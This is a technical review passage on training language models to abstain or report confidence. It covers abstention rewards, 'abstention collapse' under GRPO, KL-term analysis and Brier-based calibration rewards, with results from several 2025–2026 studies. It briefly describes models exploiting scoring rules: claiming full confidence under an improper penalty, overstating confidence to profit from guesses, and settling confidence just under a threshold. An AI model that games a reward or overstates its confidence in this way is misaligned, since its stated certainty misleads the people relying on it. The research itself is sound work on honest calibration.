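Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but Granite changed far more abruptly. It abstained on 7% of questions when the reward was −0.25 and on 78% when it was 0. Granite got about half of the questions right before training, so many of them may have been close to the 50% threshold, where a small change in the reward can change whether the model answers. Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly, and it changed gradually.

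The results for Qwen are less encouraging than the trend suggests. With an abstention reward of 0, it was wrong about as often as before training and right about ten points less often. Its score on the reward it trained on fell from 38.1 to 28.7 per 100 questions. At +0.3, it improved on its own reward but lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so a difference of ten points could be due to chance. They also didn't train either model with an accuracy-only reward, so their results show the effect of changing the abstention reward rather than adding one.

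They then trained Granite on competition mathematics without multiple-choice options. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03% of problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention, so GRPO has very few abstentions to reinforce.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning solved this problem. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", which gives the model no information about what it knows but makes abstaining a familiar response. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, this model solved 35% of the problems, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. It made half as many errors as the untrained model, but its accuracy was 11 points lower. Compared with the model trained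 by reinforcement learning alone, it gave only eight fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and 31 fewer correct ones. Replacing the reference answers to problems the model had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, worked worse, with 21% correct and 34% wrong.

On MedMCQA, where Granite already abstained sometimes, prior fine-tuning helped little. At an abstention reward of −0.25, both fine-tuned versions and the one without fine-tuning got about half of their answers right. At a reward of 0, R-Tuning kept Granite from abstaining on most questions, but the model was then wrong about as often as it was right.

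### How much does the comparison prove?

The number of errors avoided per correct answer lost varies a lot between experiments. *KARL* reports a separate test of both rewards on the same two models that Wei and colleagues used, but with training questions from NQ instead of CRAG. On NQ, the accuracy-only Llama got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong, and the abstention-aware one got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. That is 1.5 errors avoided per correct answer lost, compared with 6.0 in Wei and colleagues' results for Llama on NQ without documents. Part of the difference is that the abstention-aware Llama in *KARL* answered 46% of the questions, compared with 75% for the earlier one. Qwen answered only 17%.

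In one of *KARL*'s tests, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, the accuracy-only reward did better even by the truthfulness score. The accuracy-only Llama got 82.4% right and 17.6% wrong, for a score of 64.8, while the abstention-aware Llama got 71.9% right and 10.0% wrong, for a score of 61.9. When a model already gets most questions right, it has fewer errors to avoid, so a little unnecessary caution removes more right answers than wrong ones.

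The direct comparisons use models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Wei and colleagues also trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, but report no accuracy-only versions of the larger models. Training with the abstention-aware reward lowered Llama-3.3-70B's average hallucination rate across the four question sets from 28.6% to 21.0% with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the reward still helps at that size.

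All of these experiments also use questions with short answers that a program or another model can check, and the reward treats each response as a whole as right, wrong or an abstention. The results may not carry over to long answers, which can contain true statements, false ones and an admission of ignorance at once.

Automatic graders add some uncertainty. Wei and colleagues repeated the CRAG test with three different models as judges, and the abstention-aware Llama's hallucination rate stayed between 18.2% and 20.2%. They did not repeat the test for the accuracy-only model, and judges that agree can still make the same mistakes. *TIAR* used an 8-billion-parameter model to grade answers in both training and testing, and cites 82.3% agreement between that judge and human annotators. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, 10% to 21% of the MATH answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in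 notation. Such mistakes distort the score, and with an abstention-aware reward they also penalise the model for correct answers, which lowers the apparent value of answering and can teach it to abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions.

A grader can also correctly mark an answer as right when the model had little basis for giving it. Wei and colleagues illustrate their judge's accuracy with the question of how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model found no document that mentioned a win and answered 0. She has never won it, so the judge marked the answer correct. But finding no mention of a win in a few retrieved documents is weak evidence that she never won, and the answer gets full marks under both rewards.

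## Why do some models trained with error penalties stop answering?

Two of the models in the previous experiments came to abstain on every question: the puzzle solver that *Honesty over Accuracy* trained with λ = 20, and the Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained with an abstention reward of +0.3. Always abstaining is the best policy if q is below the answering threshold on every question. But there was at least one puzzle that the λ = 0 solver got right every time it tried, so a model that never answers loses points it could have earned. When a model comes to abstain on nearly everything, including questions it can answer, this is called abstention collapse.

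### How abstentions take over a training run

*KARL* reports training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQ with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Abstentions rose and accuracy dropped within the first steps at all three batch sizes tested (64, 128 and 256), and at 64 the model soon abstained on every question. With an accuracy-only reward, abstentions disappeared and accuracy climbed.

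To find the cause, the researchers sampled eight responses per question from Llama and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A group of responses can change how often the model abstains only if it contains both abstentions and other responses. The most common groups of this kind contained errors and abstentions but no correct answers. In these groups, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it scores higher than an error.

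Hard questions produce many groups that contain both errors and abstentions but no correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question 90% of the time, and 5% of those answers are correct. Then 41% of groups of eight responses are of this kind, while 16% contain at least one abstention and at least one correct answer.

As the model abstains more often, the variation within groups of responses disappears. If it answers a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses consist entirely of abstentions, and at 0.1% the figure is 99%. These groups provide no training signal, so the model stops learning before it has found the correct answers that would have made answering worthwhile. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap".

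This explains why a collapsed model stays collapsed better than it explains why the model collapses in the first place. When q is 5%, the reward is supposed to push the model towards abstaining. It is unclear why the model also stops answering questions it usually gets right, since most groups for those questions favour answering.

### Why the KL term doesn't hold the model back

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, the system first decides whether to answer, and does so with probability

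σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

Training adjusts the score v, and the model answers with probability σ(v). This probability is close to 1 when v is large and positive, and close to 0 when v is large and negative. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is σ(v)m. Its derivative with respect to v is σ(v)(1 − σ(v))m, which is almost zero when the model nearly always answers or nearly always abstains.

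Reinforcement learning usually includes a second term to stop the model from drifting too far. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the original model. If the original model answers with probability π₀ = σ(v₀) and the current one with probability π = σ(v), the divergence for this decision is

KL = π ln(π/π₀) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))

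Its derivative with respect to π is ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀)), which simplifies to v − v₀. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to v is σ′(v)(v − v₀). The two terms together give a gradient of

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The KL term pulls the model back toward its starting point. The difference v − v₀ grows in size as the model moves away, but σ′(v) shrinks exponentially as v falls, so the pull still fades. The table shows this for a question the model should answer, with q = 0.95, λ = 4.5 and β = 0.01. The original model answers it 88% of the time.

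| Score v | Chance of answering | σ′(v) | Reward gradient | Pull of the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 88% | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.000005 |

Both forces push towards answering in the last three rows, but by the last row they are too weak to have much effect.

The KL penalty for abstaining on everything is also limited. If the original model answers 88% of the time, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which reduces the reward by only 0.002 points when β is 0.001, the value in *KARL*. Che and colleagues estimate that β would have to exceed about 0.12 to make total abstention worse than the original behaviour in a typical case, and they give 0.001 to 0.05 as the usual range. Swapping the two models in the KL formula would help, because the penalty would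 then grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero, but standard training uses the other order.

### What a collapse requires

A vanishing gradient slows learning without deciding its direction. If every question had its own score v, training would settle where the bracket above equals zero, at v = v₀ + m/β. For small β, this is positive when m is positive and negative when m is negative, so the model would follow Chow's rule. Che and colleagues show that a collapse in their model needs three conditions:

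1. Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average q is below the answering threshold.
2. The questions share a bounded internal signal, so that the model can't adjust its decision on each one separately.
3. The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The shared signal carries the pressure from hard questions to easy ones. In the theory, v is a constant plus a weight multiplied by a signal between 0 and 1. Errors on hard questions lower the constant, which lowers v for every question. The model could keep answering the easy ones if the weight grew enough to compensate, but the gradient for the weight also contains σ′(v), and the time needed grows exponentially with the weight required. A collapsed model can therefore recover in principle, but perhaps not within any realistic training run.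 In one simulation with a weak signal, the model was still more likely to abstain than to answer on every question after 10 million units of training time.

The first condition explains why a simulated model can collapse at one penalty and learn normally at another. Che and colleagues simulated equal numbers of questions with q = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for an average of 0.55. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%, and the model stopped answering at all three levels of signal quality tested, even though the best policy with the strongest signal was to answer 47% of the questions. With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%, and the model didn't collapse.

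The same condition fits Jha and colleagues' results well. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it answered, and it mostly stopped answering once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen started at 71%, above all four thresholds, and never stopped answering. The test set was small, so the match could be partly luck.

### A rising reward can hide the collapse

Suppose λ is 4.5, and q is 0.25 on the 80% of training questions that are hard and 0.95 on the 20% that are easy. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725.

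| Policy | Mean reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 | 100% |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0% |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 | 20% |

A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing makes 94% of the possible improvement in reward. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the mean reward rises toward zero, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. On a chart, this looks like a run that improves quickly and then levels off. To notice the problem, a developer would also have to track the share of questions the model answers, preferably on questions it is known to answer well.

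### A collapse within ten steps

To test whether a real language model behaves this way, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA with λ = 4.5. To meet the first condition, they built a training set in which the model was right 15% to 35% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% of the time on the rest. The model had to begin each response with either a token for answering or a token for refusing, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering.

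The researchers measured that probability on 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. In all three runs, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When they made the model answer the same questions, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct at the checkpoints, so it had stopped answering without losing the ability to answer correctly.

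A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL term and all the random numbers the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, which is strong evidence that the pressure to stop answering came from the hard questions. The gradients also matched the theory's predictions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured zero and the KL gradient was less than a billionth, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

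The 7-billion-parameter version already abstained on about half of the questions it could answer when it had the option. In a single run, it also collapsed by step 10, but it later recovered. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still abstaining on a good share of the questions it could answer. Its control run rose to 0.93 within ten steps and never collapsed.

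The experiments show that collapse can happen in a full language model. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a language model uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. It is less clear how often collapse happens in practice. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the researchers designed the training mixture so that answering would lose points on average. Even after they corrected for grading mistakes, the average q was about 46%, far below the 82% threshold. The models also had to decide at the first token whether to answer, which made abstaining a single, sharply defined action. A model that can reason first, or express doubt in its own words, might respond differently.

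### How GRPO erases the error penalty

Che and colleagues' method subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. A collapse can therefore occur without GRPO's division, although that division creates a separate problem.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive it for groups with only two reward values. Suppose a share ρ of the responses has the higher reward H and the rest have the lower reward L. The mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, and the standard deviation is (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). A response with the higher reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the mean, and one with the lower reward is ρ(H − L) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels H − L, which leaves advantages of the same form as under an accuracy-only reward:

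A_H = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

A_L = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The advantages depend only on the proportions. If two of eight responses are abstentions and six are errors, ρ is a quarter, so each abstention gets +1.73 and each error −0.58, whether λ is 0.1, 1 or 100. The penalty also has no effect in groups with only correct answers and errors, or only correct answers and abstentions. It can affect the advantages only when a group contains all three outcomes. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training, so their method drops the division.

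If training normalises rewards within groups, a group containing only errors and abstentions favours abstaining as strongly with a reward gap of 0.1 as with a gap of 1. This may explain the earlier report that coverage fell abruptly when abstentions scored only 0.1 more than errors.

The distortion is greatest when the model rarely answers. Most groups that give any signal then contain one answer and G − 1 abstentions. Let the answer's reward be r, which is 1 if it is correct and −λ if it is wrong. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

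(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

When one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the error penalty λ. For a group of size G and a probability q of being correct, the average advantage of answering is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive when q is above 1/2. The model therefore trains as if λ were 1, with an answering threshold of 50%.

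With an intended penalty of 4.5, this pushes the model to answer questions with q between 50% and 82%, where answering loses points. If the model starts to answer them more often, groups with several answers become common, so the intended penalty takes effect again and the model answers less. Che and colleagues calculate that a model with a separate score for each question would settle at an answering rate of the order of 1/G, where G is the number of responses sampled per question. Its behaviour on these questions would therefore depend on how many responses the developer samples rather than on how heavily errors are penalised. A penalty below 1 has the opposite problem. With λ = 1/3, a model that rarely answers would learn to keep abstaining on questions with q between 25% and 50%, even though answering would gain points.

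Che and colleagues confirmed the calculation by checking every possible group for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also tested it on an answer-or-abstain gate with four adjustable parameters, attached to a language model whose weights stayed fixed. When answers were rare, changing λ made no difference to the gate's training. They didn't test this prediction by training a full model with GRPO.

Some training systems discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones, but this doesn't prevent a collapse either. At an answering rate of 0.1%, the system would have to sample about 125 groups of eight responses to find one that contains an answer. Each update then has a larger effect, but the expected progress per sampled response is the same as it would be without discarding.

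### Making abstention less attractive on questions the model can answer

*KARL* tries to prevent the collapse by changing the reward and the order of training. If at least one of the eight sampled responses is correct, a correct answer scores +1, and an error or abstention scores −1. If none is correct, an abstention scores +1 and an error scores −1.

This reward can't remove the early pressure by itself, because in a group of errors and abstentions, scores of +1 and −1 produce the same normalised advantages as 0 and −1. *KARL* therefore starts with a stage in which half of the questions use an accuracy-only reward. Errors and abstentions score the same on those questions, so groups that contain nothing else provide no signal. The other half use the new reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The table shows results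 for Llama on NQ.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Abstention-aware reward (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Both stages, first one entirely accuracy-only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The new reward alone did about as well as the ordinary abstention-aware one, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first stage. The model in the last row had the opposite problem. It never abstained after a stage of accuracy-only training, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Something similar happened when the researchers trained on questions that the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time. The trained model abstained on only 0.5% of the NQ test questions and got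 51% wrong.

Compared with the abstention-aware reward, the full method gave Llama 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more errors per 100 questions. The tradeoff was worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gained 14.4 correct answers and 19.1 errors. Its truthfulness score fell from 6.8 to 2.1 because fewer than half of the extra answers were right. *KARL* gives more weight to a different measure, which adds coverage times the share of responses that aren't errors to the abstention rate times accuracy. A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that always answers scores its accuracy. The score is never negative, however many errors a model makes. The method beat the abstention-aware reward on this measure in seven of eight comparisons.

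*TIAR* keeps the ordinary abstention-aware reward. As described earlier, it also takes the share of attempted answers that are wrong, subtracts the share that are correct, and adds the result to the advantage of each abstention.

*TIAR* adds this number as an adjustment after normalisation, instead of using it as the reward for abstaining. GRPO normalises all rewards in a group with the same mean and standard deviation, so changing the abstention reward would also change the advantages of the answers. The table compares the options for a group with one correct answer, four errors and three abstentions, where the adjustment is +0.6.

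| Method | Correct answer | Each error | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-aware reward | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| Adjustment used as the abstention reward | +1.34 | −0.99 | +0.87 |
| Adjustment added after normalisation | +1.98 | −0.90 | +1.14 |

Using the adjustment as a reward weakens the signal from the one correct answer by about a third. In the researchers' test, the adjustment lowered average accuracy on AbstentionBench from 67.1% to 66.3% and raised the abstention F1 score only from 72.5 to 72.6. F1 combines the share of necessary abstentions that a model makes with the share of its abstentions that are necessary.

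Adding the adjustment after normalisation protects correct answers but doesn't solve collapse. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the adjustment adds one point to the advantage of abstaining, which strengthens the pressure that *KARL* is meant to remove. When a group contains only abstentions, there are no attempts from which to calculate the adjustment, so it can't help a model that has already collapsed.

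The results are mixed as well. *TIAR* claims the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but it counts a category if the method came first or tied for first with either of two models. With Llama, the method led alone in only one category, by 0.2 points. On a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, it scored 97.9 with Llama, compared with 95.8 for the plain abstention-aware reward, but with Qwen3-8B it scored 79.3, compared with 85.2. Accuracy on questions about changing facts was 55% when the adjustment had a weight of 1, 56% at 0.5, 37% at 0.3, and 54% with no adjustment. The dip at 0.3 has no obvious cause and may be noise, since each setting had only one training run.

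### Why Wei and colleagues' models kept answering

Wei and colleagues trained with the same rewards of +1, 0 and −1 that led to a collapse in *KARL*, yet their models kept answering between a third and two-thirds of the questions. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this is compatible with their theory. With λ = 1, GRPO's distortion doesn't change the threshold, because it replaces the penalty with the value it already had. A collapse also requires an average q below 50%, and training questions that come with retrieved documents may be easy enough to keep the average above that. Finally, a rising mean reward during a run of normal length doesn't rule out a collapse, because the mean reward also rises in a collapse.

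The point about average q fits part of the evidence. In *KARL*, Llama was right on 39% of NQ questions before training, which is below the threshold, whereas Wei and colleagues' Llama, trained only for accuracy and given documents, was right on 52% of test questions. The argument about mean reward is weaker here because Wei and colleagues reported coverage directly, and it hadn't collapsed.

Another of their runs is harder to reconcile with the theory. When they raised the abstention reward to +0.5, the threshold became 75%. The average q was probably below that. The model trained with an abstention reward of −0.5 got 57.7% of the questions right and abstained on 15.4%, so it would have reached only 73% even if it had correctly answered every question it skipped. Yet the model trained at +0.5 answered 66% of the questions.

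A model can therefore meet the first condition without collapsing, at least over a run of that length, possibly because the documents gave Llama a clearer indication of which questions it could answer than the bounded signal in the theory allows. Che and colleagues find that a model with an unbounded signal escapes the collapse. Batch size also matters. *KARL* reports total abstention only at the smallest of the three batch sizes it tested, and the abstention-aware Llama in its main comparison still answered 46% of NQ questions. To avoid relying on these details, Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and leaving the decision to abstain until deployment.

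## Is it better to train a confidence report and decide on abstention afterwards?

An abstention-aware reward trains a model to estimate its chance of being right and to decide whether to answer, both at once. Che and colleagues propose separating the two. The model gives a confidence, c, with every answer as its estimate of q. Whoever deploys the model chooses an answering threshold, t, and the system shows the answer only if c is at least t. Because the model itself never abstains, it cannot learn to abstain on everything.

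This only works if c is close to q. An accuracy-only reward does not bring c closer to q, because a correct answer gets the same reward at any stated confidence.

### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, is (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that states 90% loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The expected loss for an answer with correctness probability q is

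q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (c − q)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when c = q. Honest reporting is therefore optimal, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Some other sensible-looking penalties, such as |c − Y|, lack this property. The expected value of |c − Y| is q + c(1 − 2q), so when q is 70%, the model would minimize its loss by claiming 100%.

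The other term, q(1 − q), is a problem if the Brier score is the whole reward. A model that reports its confidence honestly scores −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.25 for a coin flip and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. It could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this, because the expected score becomes q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q.

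| Correctness probability q | Brier score only | Plus 1 point if correct | Plus 2 points if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The middle version is the reward in RLCR, the method that Luo and colleagues compared with their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they prove that a correctness bonus can do the same for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties. The logarithmic score doesn't meet this condition, because its penalties of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one are unbounded. With a bonus of 1 point, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is reported at 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still lower than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer reported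 at zero confidence. With a bonus of w points, becoming more accurate lowers the score when q is below 1/(1 + eʷ).

RLCR also rewards lucky guesses differently from the methods in earlier sections. If a model guesses a birthday and reports its true confidence of 1/365, it gains about 0.005 points if it is right and loses almost nothing if it is wrong. If it claims 95% confidence, it gains 0.9975 or loses 0.90, for an average of about −0.90. A lucky guess earns a substantial reward only when the model overstates its confidence, and the total loss from overstating on the other 364 occasions is far larger than that reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale the 0.005 points up into a large advantage, but Damani and colleagues omit that step.

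### One reward for every error penalty

The confidence reward and the abstention-aware reward are more closely related than they look. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the first by averaging the second over all thresholds. For a given t, let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 2t − 1 and an error −1. Under these scores, answering is better than abstaining when q is above t. Now suppose the system shows the answer at every threshold up to c and withholds it at every threshold above c. The average scores are

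correct: ∫₀ᶜ 1 dt + ∫꜀¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: ∫₀ᶜ (−1) dt + ∫꜀¹ (2t − 1) dt = −c²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. Training a model to maximise them prepares it for every threshold between 0 and 100%, with equal weight on each, so the developer doesn't need to choose λ before training.

Wu and colleagues also tried a weighting that concentrates on thresholds near 0 and 100%, for users who want either every guess or only near-certain answers. The resulting reward is a version of the logarithmic score, which they keep bounded by treating any confidence very close to 0 or 100% as slightly less extreme.

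### What the reward does to accuracy and confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two datasets, the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs described earlier and a set of 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The RLCR model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The last column shows how often the correct answer had higher confidence in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, where 50% is chance.

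| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% |
| | Accuracy-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |
| HotpotQA, six other test sets | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| | Accuracy-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |
| Mathematics, same task | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 56% |
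| | Accuracy-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 47% |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 67% |
| Mathematics, five other test sets | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.45 | 53% |
| | Accuracy-only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 52% |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 60% |

On HotpotQA, the accuracy-only model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model gets by reporting about 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

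Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, although the accuracy-only model may have been at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to state a confidence. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty first barely helped, leaving its calibration error at 0.34. The RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis, which also cut its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

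Good calibration is not enough for abstention, though. A model that stated 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24 against RLCR's 0.21, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Other methods sometimes ranked answers better than RLCR did. The average probability that the accuracy-only model gave to the tokens of its answer ranked HotpotQA answers correctly in 72% of pairs, slightly better than RLCR. In mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict errors reached 78%, compared with 67% for RLCR. On unfamiliar test sets, RLCR ranked answers better than either method.

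Its calibration was much worse there too, with errors of 0.21 and 0.25. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct one. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

### Does the skill carry over to other subjects?

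Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics and SimpleQA. Putting the threshold in the prompt had failed in their early experiments, so they used two sources of confidence instead. One was a confidence number that the model generated, trained with the reward above. The other was the critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, a good prediction of the reward is an estimate of q, so the critic provides a confidence without extra training.

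The mathematics test, BeyondAIME, has 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in a well-known American competition. "Right decisions" are correct answers that were shown and wrong answers that were withheld, at a confidence threshold of 50%. GPT-5, a much larger 2025 model, stated its confidence without this training.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Correct ranked higher | Right decisions | SimpleQA accuracy | Correct ranked higher | Right decisions |
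|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 72% | 33.8% | 6.2% | 56% | 14.2% |
| Accuracy-only | 36.1% | 79% | 38.8% | – | – | – |
| Stated confidence | 39.5% | 90% | 78.2% | 5.8% | 70% | 54.0% |
| Critic | 38.7% | 88% | 79.7% | 3.1% | 73% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71% | 71.8% | 43.8% | 84% | 72.9% |

In mathematics, the trained 4-billion-parameter model was better than GPT-5 at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones, though it solved far fewer problems. It made the right decision about whether to answer 78.2% of the time. Withholding every answer would have given it 60.5%, so it did distinguish between answers to give and answers to withhold. With 100 problems, the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

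Wu and colleagues conclude from SimpleQA that calibration is a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge. The model's ranking of answers by confidence did carry over, but its level of confidence did not. It made the wrong decision about whether to answer on 46% of the questions. Since only 5.8% of its answers were right, it must have given a wrong answer with a confidence of 50% or more on at least 40% of all questions. Withholding every answer would have been the right decision on 94% of them. A developer could raise the threshold for factual questions, but would need labelled factual questions to know how far.

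### The cost in accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026) found in *RL-ARC* that confidence training can reduce accuracy more than the first RLCR experiments suggested. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy followed by calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy-only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
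| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

The Llama model scored more than seven points lower with RLCR. RL-ARC, the paper's own method, recovered most of the loss. It asks the model to report both c, its confidence in its answer, and r, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. When the answer is correct, the reward falls by a multiple of (c − r)², so a high c earns the full reward only if r is equally high. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls by a multiple of r².

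With these terms, honest reporting is no longer optimal. The penalty on r for wrong answers lowers the best r, and the penalty on the gap between c and r then lowers the best c too. If both multiples were 1, the best report for an answer with q = 50% would be 40%. Since models tend to be overconfident, a reward that favours understatement may bring their reports closer to the truth, which could explain part of the lower calibration error.

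Results also depend on the starting model. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of the method from Wu and colleagues, the model's confidence ranked mathematics answers no better than chance. When they used Qwen3-8B instead, the model's confidence ranked the answers correctly in 71% of pairs.

### Why a mandatory report doesn't collapse

A Brier-scored report avoids the collapse described earlier, in which the gradient fades as the model stops answering. The slope of the expected score with respect to c is 2(q − c), which is zero only when c equals q. If the model states 0% on a question where q is 95%, the slope is 1.9, close to its maximum. The model also keeps answering, so every response provides new evidence about which questions the model can get right.

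When the model writes its confidence as text, the gradient doesn't depend only on the slope in c. It also depends on how often the model picks each token, such as "95", and a token it almost never picks receives almost no gradient, just as with answering. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because language models start out overconfident, not stuck at 0%.

They give 2 points for a correct answer instead of RLCR's 1. With 1 point, an answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0 whether it is wrong (0 − 0) or right (1 − 1), so the score doesn't reward the model for getting it right. If a correct answer earns w points, each small increase in q, the probability of being correct, raises the expected score by w − 1 + 2c times as much, where c is the stated confidence. This multiplier is positive at every confidence level if w is above 1. A larger w might also reduce the accuracy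 losses that Lee and Lee measured, which would be easy to test.

The protection depends on the score changing with the reported confidence, as a variant of the simulation shows. When Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the learned confidence moved to 0.7499, just under the threshold of 0.75, and the deployed system did no better or did worse at every setting they tried. Honest reporting still earned the maximum score under this rule, but changing a report below the threshold no longer changed the score, and that was enough to cause the failure.

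Without that change, the model trained to report its confidence answered 44% of the questions when λ = 4.5 and the internal signal was strongest. This was close to the optimal 47%, and the model earned 97% of the best possible score.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had made it stop answering within ten steps. With the confidence report, coverage at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

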